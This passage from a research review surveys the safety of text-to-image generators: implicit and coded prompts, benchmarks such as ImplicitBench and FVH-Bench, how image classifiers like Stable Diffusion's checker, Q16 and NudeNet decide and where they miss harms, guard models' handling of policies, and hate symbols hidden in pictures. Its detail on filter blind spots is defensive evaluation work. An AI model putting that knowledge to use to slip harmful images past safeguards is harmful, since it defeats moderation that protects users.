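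Multiplying across the rows gives about 1,070 unsafe pictures. Around 215 of them (20%) came from prompts that the classifiers flagged, and around 600 (56%) from prompts that the raters considered unsafe. So a filter that matched the raters' judgments would have caught nearly three times as many unsafe pictures as the classifiers, but would still have missed 44%.

Even 56% is probably too high. The raters judged the image first, then saw it again beside the prompt when they judged the prompt. Someone who has just seen a dead horse in blood is more likely to find "ketchup" suspicious. The text classifiers received only the prompt, so hindsight may explain part of the gap between people and software. A fairer test would use raters who had seen only the text.

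The researchers also tried two publicly available text classifiers. The table shows each classifier's error rates, calculated from the paper's figures on the assumption that the raters' judgments of the prompts are correct.

| Text classifier | Recall | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private classifiers combined | 31% | 16% | 0.57 |
| Perspective API, built for online comments | Under 1% | 0% | 0.50 |
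| Classifier trained on Reddit posts | 61% | 48% | 0.56 |

None of the classifiers did much better than chance on these prompts. The Reddit classifier caught twice as many unsafe prompts as the private ones, but it also flagged nearly half of the safe ones. A lower threshold might give the private classifiers similar results, but it would not make them much better at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones.

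Checks on the finished picture did far better. In 9.9% of all pairs, or about 14% of the unsafe pictures, the private image classifiers missed a harm that the raters saw. The gap between text and image classifiers was greatest for prompts in which at least two raters saw coded language. Among these, text classifiers caught 8.8% of the unsafe prompts, while image classifiers caught 98.9% of the unsafe pictures. These prompts disguise requests for visible harm, but the disguise doesn't hide the harm in the finished picture.

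The image classifiers' success depends on the kind of harm. They caught 99.5% of the unsafe pictures in sexual pairs, which made up over half of the total, but 58.8% in violent pairs. They would have scored much lower overall if participants had looked mainly for violence.

The contest can't be used to estimate how often harmless prompts yield harmful images in everyday use, because participants kept trying until they found something harmful and chose what to submit. They tried about 12,000 different prompts and submitted about 1,240. One enthusiast tried 7,161 prompts and contributed 566 of the 1,518 pairs. The researchers limited this person's effect on their analysis by using random samples of the person's work. However, the counts in the table of raters and classifiers add up to 1,520, so that table seems to include all of the enthusiast's pairs. Web traffic suggests that more than half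 of the participants were in North America and almost none were in Africa.

### Stereotypes that the raters did not see

Participants and raters mostly agreed about nudity. They hardly ever agreed about stereotypes.

| Harm in the picture | Pairs participants labeled | Pairs at least one rater labeled | Pairs three or more raters labeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 821 | 828 | 769 |
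| Violent or graphic | 322 | 386 | 214 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 150 | 3 |
| Hate symbols, hate groups and harassment | 36 | 119 | 4 |

Exaggeration doesn't seem to fully explain the disagreement between participants and raters. Participants earned points for harmful pictures, but they had the same incentive to exaggerate nudity and violence, and the raters confirmed most of those reports. Quaye and colleagues suggest that people's backgrounds shape what they recognize as a stereotype, and they acknowledge that the 14 raters were probably much less diverse than the participants. A participant who belongs to the group in the picture may notice an insult that an outsider would miss.

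The way the contest presented pictures may also have contributed. Participants saw up to 12 pictures at once and could try the prompt again, whereas the raters judged one picture at a time. A single picture of a poor man from a particular country is unremarkable, but it becomes evidence of a stereotype when the generator draws nearly every man from that country as poor. The researchers acknowledge that their data cover harm in single pictures, not patterns across many.

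People can agree on whether a picture contains a stereotype when the picture is crude enough. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) gave five open generators explicit requests for offensive caricatures. Their annotators found stereotypes in 43.6% of the images and agreed substantially, though less than they did about nudity or gore. All eight annotators had a Greek cultural background, which may have made agreement easier. A caricature is close to explicit harm because an annotator can point to the exaggerated feature.

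A developer who trained a filter on Nibbler's majority votes would have 769 examples of sexual pictures and three of stereotypes. The filter would learn almost nothing about stereotypes, and a test that used the same votes as the correct answers wouldn't reveal the problem. Keeping every rater's vote would preserve 150 possible examples of stereotypes, though some would be one person's mistake.

### Prompts that hint at a subject

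A prompt can also describe something without naming it. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call this an implicit prompt and built ImplicitBench, a set of more than 2,000 of them. They had GPT-4 write over 200 descriptions of familiar things, such as landmarks, foods and logos, and about 300 descriptions of celebrities, all without names. One prompt describes an iron lattice tower in France that symbolizes the romance of Paris. Six generators made four pictures per prompt.

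When prompts hinted at familiar things without naming them, the six generators showed the intended subject in 81.6% (Stable Diffusion 1.5) to 89.0% (DALL-E 3) of pictures. For logos, the range was only 36% to 61%. Generators that followed ordinary prompts better also tended to do better with hints. A list of banned names therefore becomes less useful as generators improve, because users can describe a subject instead of naming it.

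Despite its name, ImplicitBench can include explicit requests as well as hints among its unsafe prompts. The researchers searched Lexica for violent, pornographic, disturbing and hateful prompts, deleted every prompt that contained a word from an existing list of unsafe terms, and called the rest implicit. A remaining prompt might hint at something forbidden, use an unsafe word missing from the list, or be an ordinary request for horror art. By design, a filter with the same word list will pass all of these prompts, so the unsafe part of the benchmark shows only how much harm such a filter misses.

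The researchers counted a picture as unsafe if either of two classifiers flagged it: Stable Diffusion's built-in checker, which looks mainly for nudity, or the classifier from *Unsafe Diffusion*, which also covers violent, disturbing and hateful pictures.

| Generator | Hints at familiar things rendered correctly | Unsafe by the built-in checker alone | Unsafe by either classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
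| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 81.6% | 14.5% | 33.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 83.3% | 8.4% | 30.1% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 83.5% | 7.9% | 30.5% |
| Midjourney | 84.9% | 6.3% | 27.4% |
| DALL-E 2 | 83.7% | 6.5% | 13.3% |
| DALL-E 3 | 89.0% | 4.9% | 17.8% |

The results depend heavily on the choice of classifier. Midjourney looks slightly safer than DALL-E 2 with the built-in checker alone, but twice as unsafe as DALL-E 2 when the second classifier is added, mostly because of violent images. The final column contradicts the paper's introduction, which describes Midjourney as safer than the DALL-E models.

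DALL-E 3 was the best at interpreting hints, yet it produced unsafe pictures about half as often as the Stable Diffusion models. For the celebrity prompts, the DALL-E models also produced fewer recognizable celebrities than Midjourney or Stable Diffusion, and sometimes drew an invented person who matched part of the description. Yang and colleagues attribute this to OpenAI's privacy rules. So a company can keep a capable generator from drawing some of what a hint describes.

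### Whether better understanding makes generators less safe

Even so, there is an argument that generators become more dangerous as they get better at understanding language. It rests mainly on the comparison of diffusion models and multimodal generators by Leng and colleagues, and it runs as follows:

1. A harmful request produces a harmful picture only if the meaning of the request reaches the picture.
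2. Older kinds of generator often failed to render that meaning.
3. Newer kinds render it more often.
4. Therefore, part of the older generators' apparent safety was incompetence, and it will disappear as generators improve.

The opening premise is almost true by definition for requests that really are harmful, but it doesn't apply to accidents. A generator that draws real guns when someone asks for toys, or gore when someone asks for none, has misunderstood the prompt. Better understanding should reduce these accidents while making coded and slangy requests more dangerous. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

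The evidence for the second premise is the damaged pictures described earlier, which the multimodal generators rarely produced. The two diffusion models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its faster Turbo version, produced damaged pictures about as often for harmless rewrites of the 50 prompts from 4chan (75.5% and 66.5%) as for the originals (80% and 66%).

In one case, a vulgar 4chan phrase described a place as run-down and filthy. The diffusion models drew the individual words literally, while two of the multimodal generators, Janus and VILA-U, drew squalid, decaying surroundings.

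The researchers picked the 50 prompts for their varied and complex language, so the rates of damage are probably higher than for unsafe prompts in general. Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested the same model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, on prompts that described a harmful scene in plain visual terms, also with external filters off. People judged 98% of its pictures for gore prompts to be violent, the highest rate of the five models tested. The figure comes from about 50 pictures and includes mild violence, but it shows that the model can draw gore when the prompt describes it clearly, even though it fails on forum slang.

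The same model produced sexual content for only 36% of the sexual prompts, compared with 66% for another diffusion model, FLUX.1-dev. A general lack of ability is a poor explanation for the low rate, because the model draws gore reliably. Its developers may have removed more sexual than violent pictures from the training data, which would be a real safeguard, but the study didn't test this.

A rough calculation for the 4chan prompts supports the claim that incompetence explains part of the gap between the diffusion models and the multimodal generators, but not that it explains all of it. As a check on OpenAI's classifier, Leng and colleagues also used the one from *Unsafe Diffusion*. It marked 1.2% of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's pictures and 7.6% of Turbo's as unsafe, compared with 8% to 39% for the multimodal generators. Suppose that 80% of Large's pictures and 66% of Turbo's were damaged,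 and that the classifier passed all the damaged ones. Then the unsafe share among the intact pictures was 1.2/0.20 = 6% for Large and 7.6/0.34 = 22% for Turbo. This puts Turbo within the range of the multimodal generators, while Large remains a little below the safest of them. The calculation applies damage rates from 50 selected prompts to all 500, so the true correction is probably smaller.

Leng and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that a multimodal generator might expand a vague prompt into something more toxic before drawing it. They asked three of the generators to rephrase the long prompts and scored the results for toxicity with Perspective API. The average score fell from 0.368 for the original prompts to between 0.117 and 0.247 for the rephrased ones. This counts against the rival explanation, though a generator may not process a prompt the same way when making an image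 as when asked to rephrase it.

### The limits of the comparison

The study's most striking result, the gap on the long, descriptive prompts, rests on a small part of its 82,880 pictures. The researchers wrote those prompts by expanding 30 short ones, so each model's average comes from 300 pictures of only 30 subjects. TokenFlow had the lowest score of the multimodal models, 0.300, but its difference of 0.02 from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large means little with so few prompts. The damage test used different prompts, so it doesn't show how much of the gap came from damaged pictures.

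The ranking also depends on the classifier. Under the *Unsafe Diffusion* classifier, the multimodal generator Janus scored 0.313 on the long prompts, below both diffusion models (0.383 and 0.337), although the multimodal generators still scored higher on average. Leng and colleagues rely mainly on OpenAI's classifier because it agreed best with human labels.

The seven models are also not a chronological series. "Older" describes the design of the Stable Diffusion models, not their date, since they were the latest in their family when the researchers chose them. The two groups differ in training data and size as well as design, and any of these could affect how often they produce unsafe images. Comparing successive versions of one generator trained on the same data would be a cleaner test.

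Leng and colleagues switched off all external filters in their main comparison. This shows what a downloaded model can do, since its user can also switch them off, but it is less informative about a commercial service. They repeated the test with an image filter that blocked whatever it recognized as unsafe. On the long prompts, the diffusion models' scores fell from 0.280 and 0.200 to 0.190 and 0.150. Janus Pro's score fell from 0.613 to 0.443, TokenFlow's stayed at 0.300, and VILA-U scored 0.460 with the filter. The diffusion models still scored lower than the other three, but the test used a single open filter, whereas a company would use several layers.

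DALL-E 2, the only hosted service in the study, scored much lower on the long prompts, at 0.010 by the *Unsafe Diffusion* classifier. This was largely because OpenAI's filters rejected many of the requests before the model generated an image, so a company's safeguards can matter far more than the design of its generator.

### Understanding and refusal

The main reply to this argument is that understanding a coded request also gives a generator what it needs to refuse it. A generator that misses the meaning can neither reliably draw the harm nor recognize it. On this view, better understanding raises the risk only until developers train their models to use it to refuse harmful requests. DALL-E 3's results on ImplicitBench are consistent with this, as are the refusals Reuters got from ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama when it asked for sexualized pictures of its reporters.

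A more recent test found that current generators seldom refuse some other harmful requests. For *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 669 requests for pictures, such as a forged record or a diagram of a dangerous procedure, that are harmful because of what they help someone do. The pictures need not contain nudity, gore or anything else shocking. Human reviewers confirmed that each request had a clear harmful objective, so these are not implicitly adversarial prompts. They should be easier to refuse, because a model that interprets the request correctly can identify its purpose.

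The 11 generators, which included recent models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, refused an average of 2.45% of the requests. GPT Image 2 refused the most, at 5.38%, or about 36 of the 669. It also followed the requests most faithfully and produced the pictures that best realized the intended harm.

| Generator | Requests refused | Faithfulness to the request (1 to 5) | Realization of the harm (1 to 5) |
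|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 5.38% | 4.64 | 4.93 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 2.54% | 4.62 | 4.84 |
| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | 1.05% | 4.57 | 4.76 |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 2.54% | 4.09 | 4.37 |
| Wan 2.7 Image | 0.45% | 3.73 | 3.68 |

Ranking all 11 generators by faithfulness gives almost the same order as ranking them by harm, with a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. Much of this correlation follows from the study's design. The requests were for harmful things, so a picture that follows one faithfully will nearly always score high for harm, and the same three AI judges scored both qualities with the request in front of them. The correlation therefore does more to confirm the opening premise of the argument that capability brings danger than to show anything new about capable models.

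The refusal rates are better evidence because they don't depend on how the judges scored the pictures. The more faithful generators did tend to refuse more often, which fits the reply, but a rise from 0.45% to 5.38% can't offset a large improvement in the quality of the forged records.

The result from Zhu and colleagues shows that a generator can follow a request in detail, including a purpose that human reviewers found clearly harmful, and still draw it. It doesn't show that capable generators refuse too little in general, because the study chose a kind of harm that developers may have neglected, and the same generators might refuse far more requests for nudity or gore. That ability to follow a request makes refusal possible, but developers have to train refusal separately for each kind of harm or add a filter that blocks it.

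## What image classifiers detect and what they miss

An image classifier can block a harmful picture whose prompt looked harmless, but only if its developers gave it a way to detect that kind of harm. Several of the most widely used classifiers detect only nudity, so they will pass a picture of a murder even when it clearly shows the victim's body.

### How a classifier reaches a verdict

Stable Diffusion's safety checker compares each picture's CLIP vector with a fixed list of concepts. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) found in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* that the list has 17 concepts that can each block a picture and three "special care" concepts that can't block anything by themselves, which is why some sources count 17 concepts and others 20. If a picture comes close to one of the three, the checker becomes stricter about the 17. In Bumblebee, a software library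 with its own version of the checker, the adjustment is 0.01.

Suppose a concept has a threshold of 0.200 and a picture's similarity to it is 0.195. The checker passes the picture unless it is also close to a special care concept. In that case, the checker adds 0.01 to the similarity, gets 0.205 and blocks the picture.

The developers released the concepts as vectors, without the words they encode. Rando and colleagues recovered the words by running candidate words through CLIP until the vectors matched. All 17 blocking concepts concern sex or nudity, and the three special care concepts describe children. Violence, gore and hate symbols are not on the list, so the checker blocks them only by accident.

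Such accidents also lead the checker to block harmless pictures. It blocked 8 of 15 pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the researchers replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz or an unnamed man or woman. CLIP apparently places pictures of Trump near one of the sexual concepts. The checker also has trouble with busy scenes, because a single vector summarizes the whole picture and a small sexual element may barely change that vector.

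Q16 uses two learned vectors instead of a list of words. Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, named it after a question in a standard form for documenting datasets, which asks whether any of the data might be offensive or threatening. They left CLIP unchanged and adjusted one "positive" and one "negative" vector until the pair best separated a set of labeled pictures. Q16 flags a new picture if its vector **v** is closer to the negative vector **n** than to the positive vector **p**:

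cos(**v**, **n**) > cos(**v**, **p**)

If **n** and **p** both have length 1, this is the same as checking whether **v** · (**n** − **p**) is above zero. Q16 therefore multiplies each number in the picture's vector by a weight and adds up the results. A linear layer on CLIP features does the same, except that its weights are trained directly and it usually adds a constant. MultiHeaded, Qu and colleagues' classifier from *Unsafe Diffusion*, has five such layers, one for each kind of unsafe picture. All of these designs depend on the vector CLIP produces. If CLIP gives a coded insult and an ordinary decoration nearly the same vector, no choice of weights will separate them reliably.

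Q16's training pictures came from SMID, a psychology dataset in which 2,716 people rated images from 1 (immoral) to 5 (moral). Schramowski and colleagues used the 962 images that averaged below 2.5 and the 712 that averaged above 3.5. Their best version classified 96.3% of held-out images correctly, but the test was easier than real moderation because it left out images with average ratings between 2.5 and 3.5.

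A picture that Q16 classes as immoral is also not necessarily unsafe. Schramowski and colleagues took a version of Q16 that had been trained on more extreme examples and ran it on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million pictures of animals and objects. It flagged 40,501 pictures, including swastikas and Ku Klux Klan uniforms as well as 797 gas masks, 554 ticks and 397 spiders. Q16 is poor at detecting explicit nudity because SMID contains little or none, according to *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023). That study therefore used both Q16 and NudeNet, and counted a picture as inappropriate if either flagged it.

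NudeNet's developers trained an image network from scratch, rather than using CLIP, on photographs and drawings sorted into pornographic and other classes. Qu and colleagues say this classifier was trained on about 160,000 automatically labeled images, but its maker, notAI-tech, gives that number for a companion tool that locates body parts. The labels on NudeNet's project page are all for faces and covered or exposed body parts, such as bellies and feet, with none for wounds, weapons or flags.

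### UnsafeBench

*UnsafeBench* gave these classifiers the same test. Qu and colleagues searched LAION-5B, a huge index of web images, and Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated pictures, using 158 keywords covering the eleven categories of OpenAI's 2022 policy. Two of the researchers labeled each of the 12,932 images they found, and a third settled disagreements. After they discarded images too blurred or unclear to judge, 10,146 remained, of which 4,048 (40%) were unsafe.

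The annotators' agreement was 0.47 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the researchers calculated it over all three labels (safe, unsafe and unclear), two annotators chose the same label for roughly two-thirds of the images. Some of a classifier's "errors" on this benchmark are therefore probably on images that careful people disagree about.

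The researchers tested five conventional classifiers and three VLMs. One conventional classifier, NSFW_Detector, is a small network on top of CLIP that mainly detects nudity. The table gives F1 scores, and a dash means the category was outside the classifier's scope. The scores are out of date because they are from 2024 and OpenAI has replaced GPT-4V several times.

| Classifier | Hate | Violence | Sexual, all images | Sexual, real-world | Sexual, AI-generated |
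|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 0.533 | 0.648 | – | – | – |
| MultiHeaded | 0.292 | 0.426 | 0.757 | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| Stable Diffusion's checker | – | – | 0.785 | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| NSFW_Detector | – | – | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | – | – | 0.624 | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| LLaVA (VLM) | 0.210 | 0.550 | 0.780 | 0.674 | 0.866 |
| InstructBLIP (VLM) | 0.270 | 0.615 | 0.777 | 0.796 | 0.757 |
| GPT-4V (VLM) | 0.423 | 0.738 | 0.847 | 0.866 | 0.827 |

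GPT-4V was the best at detecting sexual and violent pictures, but Q16 had a higher F1 score on hateful ones. GPT-4V missed fewer hateful pictures than Q16 (14.4% versus 30.6%) but wrongly flagged more safe ones (42.5% versus 16.6%). A platform that cares most about catching hateful pictures might still prefer GPT-4V.

The F1 scores for hate are low partly because few pictures in that category were hateful, which lowers precision. The error rates and F1 scores imply a share of only about 16%. If the share were 40%, as it is for unsafe pictures in the benchmark overall, the same error rates would give Q16 an F1 score of about 0.71 and GPT-4V about 0.69. Both classifiers were still poor at recognizing some hate symbols. They labeled the same 58 hateful pictures as safe, including a tattooed swastika and a well-known antisemitic caricature.

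### Photographs and generated pictures

Three of the classifiers that mainly detect nudity did worse on AI-generated pictures than on real-world ones. Stable Diffusion's checker scored 0.833 on real-world pictures but 0.727 on generated ones, even though it is meant to check generated pictures. Qu and colleagues attribute such drops to distribution shift, meaning that the pictures a classifier is used on differ from those it was trained on. Lexica's AI-generated pictures were noisier and more complex than those from the web, and more of them were paintings or grids of several small images.

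MultiHeaded's results support this explanation. Its developers trained it on 800 AI-generated pictures, and it did better on generated pictures than on real-world ones. LLaVA's results fit less well, because its scores on generated pictures were higher by an even larger margin, without special training on such pictures. The two sets of pictures also differ in subject and in the share that is unsafe, so a difference in score between them can have several causes.

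To isolate the effect of style and layout, the researchers took 40 realistic sexual or violent pictures that the classifiers had already got right and made nine variations of each. Six looked increasingly like an oil painting, and three arranged the image into a grid of 4, 9 or 16 smaller pictures. The researchers removed cases where repainting had changed the content, leaving 17 originals and 153 variations. NudeNet, NSFW_Detector and Q16 generally made more mistakes as the painting effect grew stronger and as the grid grew larger.

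The classifiers had labeled every original correctly, so changing the pictures could not raise their scores. In another test in the same paper, the five conventional classifiers kept at least 99.9% of their correct verdicts after the researchers added faint random noise to pictures, which helps to rule out that they fail after any alteration. But such noise changes a picture far less than repainting does, and 17 originals are too few to show how much repainting affects each classifier.

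Qu and colleagues then built PerspectiveVision by training LLaVA on 80% of the UnsafeBench images, both real-world and generated. They varied the list of forbidden categories during training, so that an unsafe picture counted as safe when the list left out its category. On the remaining 20% of the images, PerspectiveVision had an F1 of 0.844, compared with 0.717 for GPT-4V. Part of that lead comes from the test images having the same sources and labelers as PerspectiveVision's training set.

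PerspectiveVision's lead over GPT-4V was smaller on five outside datasets. The individual scores average 0.815 for PerspectiveVision and 0.789 for GPT-4V, although the paper reports averages of 0.836 and 0.830. Three of the datasets appear to contain only unsafe pictures, so a classifier that flagged everything would get a perfect score on them. On the most relevant dataset, the 800 AI-generated pictures used to train MultiHeaded, PerspectiveVision scored 0.675 and GPT-4V 0.577. These scores suggest that training on generated pictures helps, but that the problem was far from solved.

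### Instructions and newer models

A VLM's verdict also depends on how the user words the instruction. On the same pictures, GPT-4V scored 0.61 when the researchers only asked it to classify each one as safe or unsafe, 0.68 when they added a definition of the category, and 0.71 when they also told it to ignore its own idea of what is unsafe. The first instruction didn't define "unsafe", so some of GPT-4V's mistakes came from applying a different definition rather than from misreading the picture.

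Two years later, Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran newer models on the same benchmark as a side test in *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, a study of image sequences. They also used the test set of LlavaGuard, a model trained specifically for moderation.

| Model | Accuracy on UnsafeBench | Accuracy on LlavaGuard's test set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.3% | 80.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0% | 83.8% |
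| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.4% | 82.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 76.3% | 80.2% |
| MiShield-8B (Lv and colleagues' own model) | 77.9% | 83.3% |

GPT-5.4's 76.3% is accuracy and GPT-4V's 0.709 is F1, so the five-point gap between them doesn't measure how much the models improved in two years. Suppose 40% of pictures are unsafe and a model classifies 76% of all pictures correctly. Its F1 is 0.57 if all its errors are missed unsafe pictures, and 0.77 if they are all false alarms. GPT-4V's score lies inside that range.

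The open model InternVL3.5-8B matched GPT-5.4 on UnsafeBench, even though it is small enough to run on a single graphics card. One possible reason is that many of the remaining errors are on pictures with disputed labels, where a more capable model has no advantage. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, but UnsafeBench scores for them are hard to find.

### Guard models

A guard model is a language model or VLM trained specifically to moderate content. Three well-known ones that accept images are Google's ShieldGemma 2, Meta's Llama Guard 4, and LlavaGuard, which comes from a group that includes two of Q16's creators. They take a written policy as input along with the image, so in principle an operator can change the policy without retraining.

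*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, CVPR 2026) compares how much of a safety classifier's policy an operator can change. LlavaGuard has nine fixed categories. Its training data pairs pictures with several versions of the policy, so an operator can exempt a category or adjust the rules within it, but can't add a new one. Llama Guard also lets an operator exempt categories from a fixed list, but any other change requires retraining. With ShieldGemma, the operator can edit the instruction or change the threshold.

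The guard models also differ in their inputs and outputs. Llama Guard 4 can judge a picture alone or together with the prompt that produced it, and Zhu and colleagues tested it both ways. LlavaGuard writes a structured report that explains its verdict, and it can end up producing such reports almost regardless of what it is asked. When Piao and colleagues asked QwenGuard, a version of LlavaGuard built on the general model Qwen, how many cars were approaching in a street scene, it wrote a safety report instead of answering.

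QwenGuard scored 84.6 on LlavaGuard's own test but only 43.6 on UnsafeBench, barely above the 41.7 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model without QwenGuard's safety training. ShieldGemma 2 scored 47.3. Llama Guard did worse than both, and the version that Piao and colleagues tested caught none of the hateful images. All three were well below GPT-4V's score with a good instruction, but the comparison is approximate because Piao and colleagues used only nine of the eleven categories.

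### When the rule changes

Piao and colleagues built *SafeEditBench* to test whether guard models follow a new rule. They had an image editor change only the harmful part of unsafe pictures, for example by turning a weapon into a camera, which produced 62 pairs of nearly identical pictures. Human annotators labeled every picture under five policies, ranging from L1, which counts every picture as safe, to L5, which forbids even a kiss. According to the supplement to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Google's Gemini wrote the policies, and their categories were deliberately unlike any in the models' training data.

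The researchers next trained copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one policy at a time, using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce given answers, while in reinforcement learning it writes its own answers and is rewarded when the verdict is right. The table reports L1 results as accuracy and results for the other policies as F1, both in percentages.

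| Training | Tested on L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 21 | 37 | 71 | 70 |
| Fine-tuning on L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning on L1 | 50 | 21 | 35 | 71 | 66 |
| Fine-tuning on L5 | 41 | 19 | 41 | 73 | 84 |
| Reinforcement learning on L5 | 42 | 18 | 38 | 72 | 73 |

The zeros in the second row are unsurprising. Every correct answer under L1 is "safe", so the model learned to output "safe" regardless of the policy. Fine-tuning on L5, the fairer example, added 14 points on L5 but made the model slightly worse on the two most permissive policies. Reinforcement learning reduced performance less, mostly because it changed the model less.

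Piao and colleagues used both methods in their guard model, SafeGuard-VL. They first trained it on captions for about 100,000 unsafe pictures. The original model often described these pictures vaguely, so a second model rewrote its captions to name the harmful details. They then trained SafeGuard-VL with reinforcement learning under written policies. The full version reached an F1 of 72.2 on UnsafeBench, compared with 41.7 for the untrained Qwen model.

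That was a large gain in recognizing unsafe pictures, but the evidence that SafeGuard-VL adapts to new rules is weak. On average across the five policies of *SafeEditBench*, the untrained model scored 48.7, the version of SafeGuard-VL trained only with reinforcement learning scored 45.6, and a version trained on edited pictures scored 49.4. With so few pictures, that last version's 0.7-point lead over the untrained model could be due to chance.

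*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured adaptation more directly. Its benchmark combines 265 pictures with different policies to make 2,000 test cases, and nearly every picture is allowed under some policies and forbidden under others. For example, a medical-education policy may allow a nude picture that a family policy forbids. The policy shift score is based on pairs of cases that share a picture but have different correct verdicts, and a model gets credit for a pair only if both its verdicts are right. A model that ignores the policy scores 0%, while one that picks each verdict by coin toss averages 25%.

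| Model | F1 | Policy shift score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.196 | 1.6% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 0.361 | 4.5% |
| QwenGuard-7B | 0.392 | 9.6% |
| SafeGuard-VL (reinforcement learning only) | 0.510 | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.398 | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.578 | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.706 | 50.6% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 0.769 | 72.1% |

All four existing guard models in the table had policy shift scores far below random guessing, meaning their verdicts seldom changed when the rule changed. SafeGuard-VL had the best F1 of the four, but its policy shift score was only 4%. A model can thus be fairly good at detecting risky content even if the policy it receives has almost no effect on its verdicts.

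Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard to attend to the policy. Three VLMs first recorded facts about each training picture, such as whether it showed a real weapon or a medical setting. A program then applied each policy to those facts to get the correct verdict. In the first stage of training, the researchers shuffled the order and names of the rules, so that the model had to read them. In the second, they gave it the same picture under one policy that forbids it and one that allows it, and added this penalty:

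penalty = max(0, m − (s_forbid − s_allow))

Here s_forbid and s_allow are the model's scores for "unsafe" under the two policies, and m is the target gap between them. If m is 1 and the scores are 0.7 and 0.5, the penalty is 0.8. A model that ignores the policy gives the same score under both, so its penalty is always the full m. Without this term, the larger model's F1 was 0.592 instead of 0.769.

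PolicyShiftGuard answers only "false", or "true" with the number of the broken rule, in about 0.16 seconds. A version that wrote out its reasoning first was less accurate, with an F1 of 0.646. Short answers are convenient for a busy service, but they give little explanation to a user who wants to appeal.

PolicyShiftGuard is much better with familiar policies than with new ones, with an F1 of 0.868 on policies of the kind it had trained on and 0.670 on policies it had never seen. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.742 on the unseen policies, although PolicyShiftGuard still had the higher policy shift score. Operators who often write unusual policies might therefore do better with a general model, if they can accept its delay of about six seconds per image.

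### Why a classifier misses a picture

A classifier can miss an unsafe picture because the picture's category is out of scope, its style is unfamiliar, or it contains a symbol the classifier doesn't recognize. Each problem needs a different remedy.

| Cause | Example | What helps | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category out of scope | Stable Diffusion's checker passes a picture of a murder | A second classifier, or a written rule for a model that follows new rules | A lower threshold for the existing concepts |
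| Unfamiliar style | NudeNet recognizes a nude in a photograph but not in a painting | Training on generated pictures in many styles | Adding categories to the policy |
| Unrecognized symbol | Q16 and GPT-4V pass a tattooed swastika | Training on pictures and captions that name the symbol | A general instruction to block hate |

Gaps in scope are the easiest to fix. Adding NudeNet to Q16 covers nudity as well as violence and hate, and Qu and colleagues calculated an F1 of 0.665 for the pair across the categories the two classifiers cover. But a second classifier adds its own false alarms, and operators can only use it to fill gaps they know about. The list of concepts in Stable Diffusion's checker was undocumented, so developers who used it could easily have assumed that it also covered violence.

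Symbol recognition is harder to improve, because the rule may already be right. GPT-4V was told to look for hateful symbols and still missed some. The results from Piao and colleagues suggest that captions can help. The Qwen model's F1 on hateful pictures rose from 24.5 before training to 33.8 after caption training and 50.6 after reinforcement learning. The hate category also includes stereotypes and insults, so these figures don't show how many more symbols the model learned.

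An operator can find out why a classifier misses harmful content by testing the same content in different forms. If the classifier catches a photograph of a swastika flag but misses a painting of one, the problem is the style. With a VLM, the operator can also ask for a description of the picture. If the model mentions the swastika but calls the picture safe, the problem is its rule. If it describes only "a tattoo", it has not recognized the symbol. Some pictures need more than one fix, because a classifier taught to recognize swastikas in photographs may still miss one in an oil painting of a tattooed arm.

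## Images that hide a message in an ordinary scene

A hidden-message image shows an ordinary scene whose large-scale pattern of light and dark also forms a word or symbol. In a well-known harmless example, the clothes of a crowd in a city street spell "OBEY". Most people notice the word when they step back, squint or shrink the picture. *Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 report that people were using AI to spread pictures with antisemitic and neo-Nazi symbols hidden in this way.

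A detector can fail to flag a hateful message hidden in an ordinary scene because it doesn't pick out the message or because it doesn't classify the message as hateful. Researchers can distinguish these causes by testing the detector on the same message against a plain background. If it flags the plain version but not the hidden one, it failed to pick out the message in the scene. If it flags neither, the hiding can't fully explain the failure.

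### The Hateful Illusion dataset

Qu and colleagues combined 62 hateful messages (23 slurs and slogans, and 39 pictures of 18 symbols) with 30 ordinary scenes to make 1,860 images. Three annotators could make out the message in 1,571 of them, which became the Hateful Illusion dataset. They noticed it at once in 1,031 images, about two-thirds of the dataset, so the harm in these was explicit to a person. For the other 540, they needed help, such as a blurred or shrunken copy. But the annotators had the list of messages, so an unprepared viewer would probably notice fewer.

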